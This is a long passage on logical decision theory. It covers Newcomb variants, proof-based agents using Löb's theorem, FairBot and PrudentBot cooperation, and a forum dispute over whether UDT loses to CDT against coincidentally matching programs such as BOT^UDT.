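This is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and one reversed label. If an agent counted only programs with the same output as hers, she would leave N out, treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed, take both boxes and get $1,000. If she instead assumed that N's output equals her own, she would expect taking both boxes to fill the opaque box and pay $1,001,000, so she would again take both and get $1,000. She gets the million only if she knows that N returns the opposite of what she does.

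N's output is as informative to the agent about her own output as an exact copy's would be. If one-boxing is 1 and two-boxing is 0, N's output is 1 minus hers. When she is uncertain what she will do, her output has a correlation of −1 with N's and +1 with a copy's. In both cases, learning one output reveals the other.

With three acts, whether an observer can infer one output from the other depends on how they differ. If a program always returns the act one step after the agent's in the cycle left, middle, right, left, she can still infer each output from the other. If she knows only that the program returns a different act from the agent's, she can rule out one act but can't tell which of the other two it returns. The dependence can also hold in only one direction. In Dai's example, a subroutine returns just the first bit of S's output, so S's output determines that bit but can't be fully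 recovered from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems depend on a function when both compute it. A defender of this definition could point out that N calls S. That call returns the same output as the agent, and N then reverses it. FDT can represent this by placing N's output below the agent's function in the graph.

But a program can disagree with S without computing S's output. Suppose S scores two acts by some rule and returns the one with the higher score, while another program applies the same rule and returns the one with the lower score. If the scores never tie, the two programs always return different acts, so each output determines the other. Both programs compute the same scores, but neither computes the other's output along the way. Full dependence therefore doesn't require equal outputs, even at an intermediate step.

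## How an agent uses a known equality of outputs

A dependence between two outputs helps an agent only if the agent can reason from it. Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem in *Controlling Constant Programs* shows how this works for a known equality, the one between agent() and the predictor's program, agent2(). The world is a constant program too, which computes how much money the agent gets:

```
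world2():
  box1 = 1000
  if agent2() = 2, set box2 = 0; otherwise set box2 = 1000000
  if agent() = 2, return box1 + box2; otherwise return box2
```

Here 1 stands for one box and 2 for both. The code of world2() on its own leaves room for four results:

| | agent2() returns 1 | agent2() returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **agent() returns 1** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **agent() returns 2** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

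The agent also knows that it will return either 1 or 2, and that agent2() = agent(). It can now work out what follows from each output:

1. Assume that agent() = 1. By the equality, agent2() = 1, so box2 holds $1,000,000. The agent leaves box1 behind, so world2() = 1,000,000.
2. Assume that agent() = 2. By the equality, agent2() = 2, so box2 is empty. The agent takes box1 as well, so world2() = 1,000.

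The agent has proved two conditionals, "if agent() = 1, then world2() = 1,000,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world2() = 1,000". Nesov calls such a pair a "moral argument" for returning 1, meaning a statement whose proof justifies the action, not a claim about ethics. The proof justifies returning 1 because the agent is programmed to return the output with the higher payoff once it has proved the pair. So the agent returns 1, agent2() also returns 1, and the agent gets the million.

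The agent can control world2() in this way even though the code of world2() already determines its output. By returning 1, it makes "agent() = 1" true and settles everything that follows from the statement, including what agent2() returns. Nesov calls this "ambient control" because the agent's influence does not come from any particular location and extends to anything the agent can draw conclusions about from statements about its own decision.

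Some readers suggested a simpler method. The agent could replace each call to agent() in the world program with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and pick the number that gives the better result. This works if the predictor calls agent() by name. In world2(), however, the substitution does not replace the call to agent2(), so the agent takes both boxes.

Nesov also considers a world program that never calls the agent by name, even to compute the agent's own action. The program calls agent1() and agent2(), while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). If the agent can prove that both return the same output as agent3(), it decides exactly as before. In this case, the agent has to infer its influence on its own action the same way it infers its influence on the prediction.

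### Why the vacuous conditional does no harm

Nesov builds on an algorithm that Slepnev had described a few weeks earlier in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). Slepnev's agent has its own source code and the world's. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U", where U is the payoff. It then returns the A from the theorem with the highest U.

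These theorems are material conditionals, which are true whenever the "if" part is false. Since the agent returns 1, "if agent() = 2, then world2() = 1,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world2() = 5,000,000" are both vacuously true. If the agent proved the second conditional, it would return 2 because that output would appear to yield 5,000,000.

Slepnev argues that this can't happen because the agent would make the "if" part true by acting on it. Suppose the agent proved both that returning 2 yields $1,000 and that returning 2 yields $2,000. It could then prove that returning 2 leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so with enough time left it could also prove that returning 2 yields more than any payoff it had found for returning 1. It would therefore return 2. But then "agent() = 2" would be true, and the agent's axioms would imply that world2() equals both 1,000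 and 2,000. So if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, the agent never finds both proofs.

One reader asked why the agent couldn't go through this argument itself, conclude that it won't return 2, and then derive anything from "agent() = 2". It can't, because the argument assumes that the agent's axioms are consistent, which the agent can't prove from those axioms.

The conditional that the agent acts on is therefore correct, but the argument does not guarantee that the conditional about the rejected output is. Another commenter pointed out that this second conditional does not describe what would have happened if the agent had returned that output, except in the sense that the algorithm uses. Because of this gap, a spurious proof can make a good act look bad and lead the agent to reject it. One proposed safeguard is for the agent to take any act as soon as it proves that it won't take that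 act.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents a version of the algorithm that starts with the best outcome and works down. In its Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, a player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its acts yields 3. It finds none, because its opponent will make the same choice. It then looks for a proof that one of its acts yields 2, finds one for cooperation, and cooperates.

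Nobody has to tell this agent where it appears in the world, because any proof about the outcome accounts for every place where its output matters. In FDT, by contrast, somebody must first draw a graph showing which systems compute the agent's function. But the proof-based agent can use only results it can prove. Soares and Fallenstein expect it to have trouble in worlds that involve chance and in worlds where other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do.

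### An equality that is true and an equality that the agent can establish

A commenter on Slepnev's post showed that an agent can choose badly by relying on true conditionals. In the example, the agent gets $1,000 if it returns 1 and $5 if it returns 2. An adviser tells it that it will get $1 if it returns 1 and $5 if it returns 2. The agent believes this and returns 2, so it gets $995 less than it could have. Yet both of the adviser's statements are true, the first because the agent didn't return 1. Another participant remarked that the distinction between truth and provability seemed to be the heart of decision theory.

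The same distinction applies to equalities. Suppose two agents each face the problem in world2(), with a predictor whose program returns whatever the agent returns. An engineer has given the first agent a proof of this, but the second agent knows nothing about how its predictor works. The first agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, as above.

The second agent can prove only that returning 1 yields either $0 or $1,000,000, and that returning 2 yields either $1,000 or $1,001,000. Slepnev's algorithm can't choose between these outputs, because neither theorem specifies a single payoff. If the agent treats agent2()'s output as independent of its own, as a CDT agent would, it returns 2. Its predictor also returns 2, and the agent gets $1,000. The second agent didn't use the equality in making its choice, although the equality was as true for it as for the first agent.

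The agent must also establish the equality before it chooses. It could run agent2() afterwards and compare the two outputs, but by then it would have already returned its own. A proof too long to find in time does not help either.

Before choosing, the agent can know that the outputs are equal without knowing what either of them is. Similarly, Yudkowsky's observer knew that the calculators on Mars and Venus would agree before she had done the multiplication. The agent needs to know that the outputs are equal and to keep both of its own possible outputs open while it works out what each would lead to.

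### The Simulator and the Correlator

Nesov stipulates that the agent knows the equality. The agent in *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* can look for such equalities itself, using a Correlator that compares source codes and a Simulator that runs programs. A third module, the Executive, divides the work and computing time between them, looks for conditionals that link each act to a payoff, and returns the best act it finds.

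The Simulator and the Correlator can use each other's results. If the Simulator finds that A() = 3, the Correlator can replace A() + B() with 3 + B(). If the Correlator proves that A() = B(), the Simulator can evaluate "if A() = B(), return 1; otherwise return 2" without running A() or B().

In this model, a CDT agent is one with a Simulator but no Correlator. It runs each function in the world program for a share of its time. If a function doesn't finish in that time, the agent treats its output as an unknown. The agent's own output is always one of these unknowns, because an agent that simulates itself never finishes.

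If the predictor in world2() is too complex to simulate, the agent is left with a formula with two unknowns, the agent's output x and the predictor's output y. The agent assumes some probability distribution over y and picks the best x. Since it does not connect y with x, it takes both boxes. With a Correlator, it might be able to prove that x = y. That would leave only two of the four results possible, and the agent would take one box.

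One reader objected that the world program for a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma calls the same agent() twice, and asked whether a CDT agent that defects picks one call at random as "myself" and treats the other as someone else. The post's author replied that if both calls are to the same function, even a CDT agent knows that it influences both, so it cooperates. To model two separate players, the programmer has to give the second one a different name, even though its code is the same.

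The reader accepted this answer, but it makes the CDT agent's choice depend on how somebody wrote the world program. Two players in separate rooms have no effect on each other, whether or not a programmer gives them the same name. The model isolates what CDT leaves out of its reasoning, but it doesn't capture why CDT leaves it out.

In response to the earlier doubt about f() + g() and g() + f(), the author showed how to derive the commutativity of addition by comparing the definitions of two recursive functions. But he admitted that the agent would have to run and compare arbitrary pieces of code, including pieces that appear nowhere in the world program. A Correlator that can do this is close to being a general theorem prover.

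The agent may need one anyway. A Correlator that looks only for similar structure can't discover that Nesov's agent2() equals agent(), because the two may have nothing in common except their output.

### Löb's theorem

Two programs with different code can sometimes establish a connection between their outputs by proving things about each other's behavior. The proofs rely on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement that S can express. If S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", then S proves φ.

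By Löb's theorem, S proves "if S proves φ, then φ" only for those statements φ that it also proves, even though we trust S to prove only true statements. This generalizes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem covers the case where φ is "0 = 1", because the conditional then amounts to the claim that S is consistent.

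The usual proof starts from a self-referential sentence ψ, which S proves to be equivalent to "if S proves ψ, then φ". The first four steps take place inside S:

1. Assume that S proves ψ. Then S also proves "if S proves ψ, then φ".
2. Since a machine can check any proof, S also proves that S proves ψ.
3. Combining these two results, S proves φ.
4. By the assumption of the theorem, φ is true.
5. S has now proved "if S proves ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So S proves ψ, and therefore also φ.

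Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* poses a puzzle about two programs whose outputs can be proved equal. Program A searches all proofs up to an enormous length for a proof that A and B return the same value. It returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. Program B does the same, possibly with different code. If there is a short enough proof that A() = B(), both programs find it and return 1, so A() = B(). Reading the two programs is enough to prove this conditional. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, there is then a short enough proof that A() = B(), so both programs return 1.

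If both searches failed, both programs would return 0, so A() = B() would still be true, even though neither program had established it.

### Two FairBots with different code

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent at first. Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to Slepnev, prove that the players cooperate. To show that the result does not depend on identical code, they consider two different implementations, FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. "Provable" means provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

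1. From the code of FairBot 2, if A is provable, then B is true.
2. From the code of FairBot 1, if B is provable, then A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves provable in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

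The outcome depends on which act requires a proof. Suppose two programs each defect if they can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate. They will defect against each other, although mutual cooperation looked just as consistent. The proof is the same four steps, with "cooperates" replaced by "defects".

FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different formal systems. It is enough that some common system supports the argument above and that each FairBot's own system proves everything the common system does. The FairBots' own systems may contradict each other. For example, Barasz and colleagues describe one FairBot whose axioms include the consistency of Peano arithmetic and another whose axioms include its inconsistency.

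No program can search through infinitely many proofs, but a FairBot that checks all proofs up to some length also cooperates with another such FairBot if the limit is high enough.

### Telling FairBot from CooperateBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would lose nothing by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker but doesn't. Few people would feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

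PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass, so these programs all cooperate with each other. For the second proof, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't prove that DefectBot will cooperate, and without that axiom PrudentBot can't rule out such a proof.

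FairBot and PrudentBot are both "modal agents", programs that choose a move using only what they can prove about how their opponent plays against them or against certain simpler programs. Barasz and colleagues prove that two modal agents' moves against each other depend only on the logical formulas that define the agents. They also prove that a modal agent treats behaviorally equivalent opponents alike. CliqueBot does not, because it defects against a reworded copy of itself.

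Two programs count as behaviorally equivalent here only if, for every opponent, Peano arithmetic proves that they make the same move. The theorem gives no guarantee for two opponents that always make the same move if their agreement isn't provable.

Another theorem shows that if a modal agent's move depends only on how its opponent responds to it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so both opponents provably cooperate with the agent, and it has no other information to tell them apart. PrudentBot can distinguish them because it also checks what they would do against DefectBot. Similarly, one can vary the input of a constant program to see whether it agrees with another program in more than one case.

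### Agreement between different methods

Two FairBots still use the same strategy, even if their code differs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, goes further and pairs programs that reach their moves by different methods. His ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the move. It doesn't search for proofs at all, yet it and FairBot cooperate with each other:

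1. If FairBot can prove that the ε-grounded bot will cooperate, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded bot cooperates too, either by chance or by copying.
3. So if it is provable that the ε-grounded bot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, this is provable.

The paper also covers CIMCIC, a program that Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced. It cooperates if it can prove the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is a weaker requirement than FairBot's, and it is close to how Nesov's agent reasons. Against the ε-grounded bot, the conditional follows directly from the opponent's code, without Löb's theorem.

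CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, so its material conditional is vacuously true. This doesn't lead CIMCIC to cooperate, because it would have to prove the conditional first. A proof would make CIMCIC cooperate, and the conditional would then be false, so no proof exists if arithmetic is consistent.

Oesterheld shows that FairBot, CIMCIC, the ε-grounded bot and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another if ε is not too large. Such programs are more "robust" than CliqueBot, but he told Filan that robustness is still an intuitive notion. A game theorist who saw some of his later work found it strange that nobody had defined it formally.

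None of these programs compares payoffs. FairBot cooperates when it finds a certain proof because its author programmed it to. In the discussion of his 2010 post, Slepnev doubted that agents that maximize their own payoffs could cooperate in the same way. To prove that such an agent will cooperate, one has to show that it won't find a proof of a higher payoff for defecting, and the agent can't show this about itself without assuming that its axioms are consistent.

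Nesov suggested that the agent could cooperate as soon as it had proved that cooperation yields some payoff X and defection yields a smaller payoff Y. Slepnev thought this would probably work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but he pointed out that the rule favors cooperation, since a proof that defection yields more would not make the agent defect. As far as he could see, even a slight asymmetry in the payoffs would break the argument for agents that really maximize.

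## Programs that match by coincidence

Two FairBots agree because each has proved something about the other. Programs can also return the same output for no common reason. If output equality made them equivalent, an agent would have to treat any program that happened to match hers as she treats her twin. The argument for doing so is short:

1. The other program's output equals mine.
2. Programs with equal outputs are equivalent.
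3. In choosing, I settle the output of every program that is equivalent to mine.
4. So in choosing, I settle the other program's output.

The first premise may be true. The second holds for constant programs, because they have no inputs on which they could differ. FDT and UDT require an agent to assume the third, and she needs it to cooperate with her twin. Yet the conclusion is plainly false for some programs.

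### CooperateBot

Suppose an agent cooperates with CooperateBot in a game with the twin dilemma's payoffs. Both programs return "cooperate", so premise 1 is true. But CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so she would have received $1,001,000 by defecting. If the argument were sound, her choice would have determined CooperateBot's output, and defecting would have left her with $1,000.

| Agent returns | An exact copy returns | CooperateBot returns |
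|---|---|---|
| "cooperate" | "cooperate", so the agent gets $1,000,000 | "cooperate", so the agent gets $1,000,000 |
| "defect" | "defect", so the agent gets $1,000 | "cooperate", so the agent gets $1,001,000 |

Someone who watched only a game in which both players cooperated couldn't tell whether the agent had faced the copy or CooperateBot. Her output would match the copy's whichever move she chose, but it would match CooperateBot's only if she cooperated.

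The argument relies on an ambiguity in "the other program's output equals mine", which can mean that the outputs are in fact equal or that they would be equal whatever the agent chose. The agent needs the second meaning to conclude that her choice determines CooperateBot's output, but only the first is true of CooperateBot.

Which premise is false depends on what "equivalent" means. If it means only that the outputs are equal, premise 2 is true by definition and premise 3 is false, because an agent whose output matches CooperateBot's doesn't determine what CooperateBot does. If it means whatever relation would make premise 3 true, premise 2 is false, because one shared output doesn't establish that relation.

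"Would be equal whatever the agent chose" is itself a logical counterfactual, and there is no agreed account of those. But the agent can look at how she would prove each equality. For the copy, she can argue that the same code with the same information must return the same output, and this proof never mentions which output it is. For CooperateBot, she has to argue that it returns "cooperate", that she returns "cooperate" too, and that the outputs are therefore equal. She can't complete this proof while she is still deliberating, because she doesn't yet know her own output. (If she did know it, she would have the separate problem of supposing something she knew to be false.)

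An agent that reasons like Slepnev's therefore correctly defects against CooperateBot. She proves from CooperateBot's code that she gets $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects. An argument for cooperating would need the conditional "if I defect, CooperateBot defects", which is true only if she cooperates, and then only vacuously.

Proving the equality in advance isn't quite enough, though. Take a program that runs the opponent's program and returns the same output. Its author can prove, without knowing either output, that it will match CooperateBot. The agreement is no coincidence, but the opponent's output determines the copying program's output, not the other way round. The agent needs an equality that she can prove without first working out what the opponent will do, as she can with her twin.

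### When someone announces the match

An agent could also learn of a coincidental match from someone else. Suppose her opponent is a sheet of paper with a move written on it, which she hasn't read. An informant has read it and can predict her perfectly. He tells her "You and the paper will make the same move" whenever this would be true, and otherwise says nothing.

If she hears the announcement, it is tempting to reason that cooperating will get her $1,000,000 and defecting only $1,000. But nothing she does will change the ink. Her way of responding to the announcement affects only whether she hears it. If she always defects when the informant is silent, the results are these:

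| | The paper reads "cooperate" | The paper reads "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| **She would cooperate on hearing the announcement** | she hears it, cooperates and gets $1,000,000 | she hears nothing, defects and gets $1,000 |
| **She would defect on hearing the announcement** | she hears nothing, defects and gets $1,001,000 | she hears it, defects and gets $1,000 |

Being disposed to defect is never worse, and it is $1,000 better if the paper reads "cooperate". An EDT agent who hears the announcement will still cooperate, since she is certain of the match. An updateless agent compares the two rows and defects. The informant never lies, so he announces a match only when there is one. But an agent who treats the match as fixed when asking what each move would bring wrongly assumes that the paper would change with her move.

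### A few defectors among many cooperators

Participants in a 2014 forum dispute disagreed about whether a program that matches an agent's choice does so by coincidence. The dispute started under Soares's post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014), which criticizes causal decision theory (CDT) for defecting against a perfect copy of itself. A commenter called dankane defended CDT, claiming that it correctly solves every problem in which other agents can't read the agent's mind (*All of dankane's Comments + Replies*). dankane counts a situation as mind reading if it depends directly on which program the agent runs and not merely on the program's output.

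Another commenter, one_forward, asked for a case where an agent who fully understands its situation would do better with CDT than with UDT. A rule that pays $1,000 only to CDT agents would be an easy but unfair example, so one_forward asked about a universe that can predict an agent's choices but has no access to the algorithm that produces them. In that universe, one_forward argued, a UDT agent can always do at least as well as a CDT agent, because it can make the same choices and will depart from them only for a better result.

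dankane replied with a population in which 99% of the agents use UDT and 1% use CDT. They meet in pairs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody knows which kind of agent the other player is. A CDT agent defects as usual. A UDT agent reasons that 99% of possible opponents will do whatever it does, so it cooperates. On the payoffs of the twin dilemma, the averages are as follows:

| Population | A UDT agent gets | A CDT agent gets |
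|---|---|---|
| 99% UDT and 1% CDT, kinds hidden | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 99% UDT and 1% CDT, kinds known | $990,010 | $1,000 |
| All CDT | | $1,000 |

When agents can't tell which kind they are facing, a CDT agent gets exactly $1,000 more than a UDT agent, though both face the same mix of opponents and no one reads anyone's mind. The other two rows reflect replies from UDT's defenders. A commenter, nshepperd, pointed out that if the players could recognize each other, the UDT agents would cooperate among themselves and defect against the rest. Another, one_forward, called the example a good one and added that a population of only CDT agents does terribly.

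Wei Dai joined the dispute to say that a version of the example had come up on the forum before, and again as an open problem at a 2013 workshop, and that he knew of little progress since 2009. Yudkowsky (2016) credits the example to Dai in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*. "LDT" stands for logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT and UDT. One argument for these theories is that they handle every problem CDT handles and more, so nobody loses anything by switching. The tournament challenges this argument because even a CDT theorist would accept it as a fair problem, yet the lone CDT agent does better than the 99 LDT agents.

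nshepperd argued that the result should surprise nobody. On this view, the CDT agents are equivalent to DefectBot, and if they arise spontaneously they are no different from a natural hazard like rocks. The UDT agents would get only $1,000 each by defecting, so they are right to cooperate and put up with a few freeloaders. dankane replied that the UDT agents are equivalent to CooperateBot, and asked what nshepperd's point was.

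Both of these claims use "equivalent" to mean giving the same output in this game. Both are true in that sense, but neither helps a UDT agent decide. If a UDT agent's code returned "defect" here, the other UDT agents would also defect, because they run the same program with the same information, while a real CooperateBot would still cooperate. UDT agents also behave differently from CooperateBots when players can recognize each other, because UDT agents then defect against CDT agents.

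dankane made a better point by imagining a UDT agent that malfunctions and defects. It too would get more than the others. This is correct, because a fault in one machine leaves the other machines as they were. But the agent is not choosing whether to malfunction. When it works properly, its output comes from the same computation as theirs, and it can't make that computation return "defect" in its own case alone.

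The origin of the CDT agents also matters. As nshepperd noted, if someone sends them in because UDT agents are known to cooperate, the UDT agents have a reason to defect, just as they might refuse a bad offer to discourage such offers. This deterrent doesn't work against defectors that arise by random mutation, because nobody decided to create them.

### A fixed program that contains the agent's answer

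In the population, each UDT agent shares its reasoning with most of its opponents, but dankane next looked for a case where UDT would lose money through coincidence alone. The player faces CooperateBot in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Before the game, Omega, the forum's name for an infallible predictor, tells the player that the opponent will make the same choice UDT would make on hearing this announcement. UDT then supposedly cooperates with CooperateBot, while CDT defects and gets more.

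nshepperd objected that UDT need not cooperate just because Omega has implied that it will. If Omega never lies, the announcement is true only because Omega has already worked out that UDT cooperates on hearing it. The problem doesn't specify what Omega would have done otherwise, so nobody can work out what UDT should do. With the sheet of paper, the rule that the informant keeps quiet filled this gap, and it turned out to favor defecting.

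So dankane dropped the announcement and had the opponent simulate UDT. nshepperd thought such an opponent was UDT, which rightly cooperates with itself. Unlike UDT, though, this program cooperates with every opponent, so dankane called it CooperateBot, "just coded in a funny way". A third commenter, lackofcheese, thought the name was clearly wrong because the program would defect if UDT defected.

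To make the example precise, dankane defined a program BOT^X for every program X:

BOT^X(Y) = X(BOT^X)

Here X(Y) is the move that X makes against Y. When BOT^X plays against an opponent Y, it does the following:

1. It receives Y's code and ignores it.
2. It runs X on BOT^X's own code, as though X were playing against BOT^X.
3. It returns the move that X returns.

BOT^X can get its own code by quining, as CliqueBot does. If X only ran its opponent, the two programs would run each other endlessly. An agent that searches for proofs avoids this.

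Since Y appears only on the left of the equation, BOT^X makes the same move against every opponent. BOT^UDT always makes the move UDT(BOT^UDT), which is also UDT's move when it plays against BOT^UDT. UDT can prove from the definition alone that the two moves are equal, without determining what they are. UDT gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, so it cooperates, and BOT^UDT therefore cooperates with everyone. CDT defects against any opponent in this game, so BOT^CDT defects against everyone.

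| | Against BOT^UDT | Against BOT^CDT |
|---|---|---|
| **UDT** | cooperates and gets $1,000,000 | defects and gets $1,000 |
| **CDT** | defects and gets $1,001,000 | defects and gets $1,000 |

dankane compares the entries within a column. Whichever program is inside the opponent, CDT does at least as well as any other player, and against BOT^UDT it does $1,000 better than UDT. Writing U(X, Y) for what X gets when it plays against Y, this means that U(X, BOT^Y) ≤ U(CDT, BOT^Y) for all X and Y.

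UDT's defenders compare UDT's result against BOT^UDT with CDT's result against BOT^CDT. BOT^X always makes the same move as X, so X can get only $1,000,000 or $1,000 against it. UDT gets the larger amount, so no program does better against its own bot (U(X, BOT^X) ≤ U(UDT, BOT^UDT) for every X). dankane also accepts this inequality, but disagrees with UDT's defenders about which inequality is relevant to choosing between the theories.

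*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a paper on timeless decision theory, had earlier constructed similar examples from Newcomb's problem. It sets aside a case in which Omega pays less to anyone who runs TDT, because a fair problem should reward agents only for what they choose. In the first of its own problems, Omega has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem and filled the opaque box if and only if the simulated agent took one box. A TDT agent who regards the simulation as an instance of her own reasoning takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent finds the same full box, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

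### The case for an accident

dankane's case is at its best when the names disappear. UDT's source code is some number, say 1893463. BOT^1893463 is then one particular program, and it cooperates with UDT, CDT and everything else. Nobody consulted the player before writing it. In the twin dilemma, by contrast, whoever sets up the game copies the player, so a different player would face a different opponent. UDT does badly against BOT^1893463 only because its own number happens to be 1893463.

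UDT's defenders ask what CDT would have got if it had cooperated with BOT^CDT. According to dankane, this question assumes something false, because CDT's output is fixed, and anything follows from a falsehood. When CDT plays against BOT^CDT, dankane argued, it "could not cause it to cooperate by changing what it does". Dankane also suggested that there may be a difference between an opponent that merely happens to simulate the agent's code and one that simulates it because the agent has that code.

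A person choosing a program to play against BOT^UDT should enter one that defects. UDT's defenders can agree, since the person's choice doesn't change the opponent. Soares and Fallenstein's programmer, who edits one of two copies before the game, is in the same situation. An agent that is already running can't replace itself with another program while leaving the copy inside BOT^UDT unchanged. It can only return an output, and the bot returns the same one.

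### The case against an accident

lackofcheese replied that BOT^UDT can guarantee the same move as the player only if the universe has, in effect, read the player's mind. UDT can respond differently to different states of information, so the bot needs the player's state of information as well as its general method. nshepperd agreed that it was hard to see how a perfect copy of the player's mind could be anything else.

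dankane insisted that no mind reading was involved, "just a coincidence". That is possible, but an agent who met such an opponent would have little reason to believe it. Even if the agent's code were only 1,000 bits long, a random string of that length would match it with a probability of about 1 in 10^301. She should conclude that somebody had copied her.

nshepperd later granted that an accidental match was less strange than it had seemed, but still denied that it counted against UDT. The analogous case is CDT against BOT^CDT, where CDT gets $1,000 but, on nshepperd's reading, would have got $1,000,000 by cooperating. If CDT cooperated there, BOT^CDT would cooperate with everyone, and UDT could exploit it by defecting. CDT has the same opportunity against BOT^UDT. The extra $1,000 goes to whichever player isn't running the program inside the bot, so it isn't evidence that CDT reasons better.

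nshepperd drew a more general lesson from this, that it is sometimes an advantage not to control the output of a computation in one's environment. UDT controls both its own move and the bot's, and has to give up $1,000 to keep the bot cooperating. CDT controls only its own.

### Red agents and blue agents

If BOT^UDT happens to contain a copy of UDT, the copy will probably differ slightly from the player, perhaps in its memories. nshepperd argued that a UDT agent could use such a difference to tell whether it was the player or the copy inside the bot.

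dankane thought this proved too much. Suppose two UDT agents are about to play against each other and someone paints one red and the other blue. If irrelevant details can justify different moves, the red agent might adopt the rule "cooperate if blue, defect if red". The blue agent would adopt the reverse, and both would defect.

nshepperd answered that the red agent has no reason to adopt that rule. Both agents know that they reason in the same way about "my color" and "the other color", and an updateless agent gives equal weight to being red and being blue. With the payoffs above, a rule that has both colors cooperate yields $1,000,000. A rule that has red defect and blue cooperate yields $1,001,000 for red and nothing for blue, an average of $500,500.

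The game against the bot lacks this symmetry, because the copy inside the bot receives no payoff of its own. Suppose a red UDT agent plays against a bot that contains a blue one. The player sees the bot's code, so it can follow the rule "cooperate if and only if the color inside the bot is the same as mine". The blue copy finds that the colors match and cooperates. The red player finds that they differ, defects and gets $1,001,000, as much as a CDT agent would. The player loses the extra $1,000 only if it happens to be blue too.

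dankane conceded the point and changed the program:

MBOT^X(Y) = X′(MBOT^X)

Here X′ is X with its irrelevant experiences chosen at random. The new program needs only the player's code and something close to the player's prior probabilities for those experiences. It doesn't need to match the player's actual memories, which might be complicated and hard to predict. A red player who reads the code of MBOT^UDT can no longer find out which color the copy inside will have.

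UDT then cooperates again, as a short calculation shows. Suppose there are n equally likely details, and the agent's rule is to cooperate on a share q of them. MBOT^UDT then cooperates with probability q. The opponent's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to the player whatever the player does, and the player's own defection is worth another $1,000. On average, the rule yields

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,

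which is highest when q = 1, so the agent should cooperate whatever its details are.

The agent has to choose its whole rule at once to get this result, as in Dai's problem of the two numbered copies. Suppose it considers only the detail it has and treats its outputs for the others as fixed. Defecting then earns it an extra $1,000 but lowers the bot's chance of cooperating by 1/n, which costs it an expected $1,000,000/n. If there are more than 1,000 possible details, defecting looks better. The agent would reason the same way about every other detail, so MBOT^UDT would always defect and the agent would get $1,000.

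With this repair, dankane's opponent chooses without regard to who is playing, and CDT still gets $1,000 more against it than UDT does. But the match between UDT and the bot also becomes harder to dismiss as accidental, because it no longer depends on any particular memory.

### What is accidental about BOT^UDT

"Coincidence" can describe how two programs came to exist or how their outputs came to agree. In dankane's story, UDT's code is in the bot by coincidence, but the outputs then agree because both players' moves are the value of UDT(BOT^UDT). There is nothing unlikely about meeting CooperateBot, which always cooperates, but an agent that also cooperates matches it by coincidence, because the two have no common reason for cooperating.

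The test that separated CooperateBot from the twin groups BOT^UDT with the twin when the player is UDT, because the player can prove that its move equals BOT^UDT's without working out either one, and the proof works equally well for "cooperate" and "defect". An unrelated program that happens to cooperate agrees with BOT^UDT only by coincidence, just as it does with CooperateBot. BOT^UDT and CooperateBot are functionally equivalent because they make the same move against every opponent, but a UDT agent should cooperate with BOT^UDT and defect against CooperateBot. The agent's choice should depend on how the opponent's output is related to its own, which can't be determined just from the function the opponent computes.

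Premise 1 of the four-step argument is therefore true of UDT and BOT^UDT even in its stronger sense. Premise 2 isn't needed, because the two moves come from the same computation, not just from two computations with the same result. Premise 3, that an agent choosing an output settles it wherever the same computation occurs, remains in dispute. If the agent supposes a different output as FDT and UDT require, the bot's move changes too, so the agent should cooperate. But if it supposes a different act as CDT does, the bot still cooperates, so the agent should defect.

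The theories disagree in the same way about the twin dilemma, and BOT^UDT doesn't resolve the disagreement. A commenter, hairyfigment, told dankane that he or she seemed only to be asserting that one way of posing the counterfactual was right by definition. "Well, yes," dankane replied, and pointed out that the game specified a particular program as the opponent, not a copy of whoever was playing.

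## Probable agreement with an unrelated algorithm

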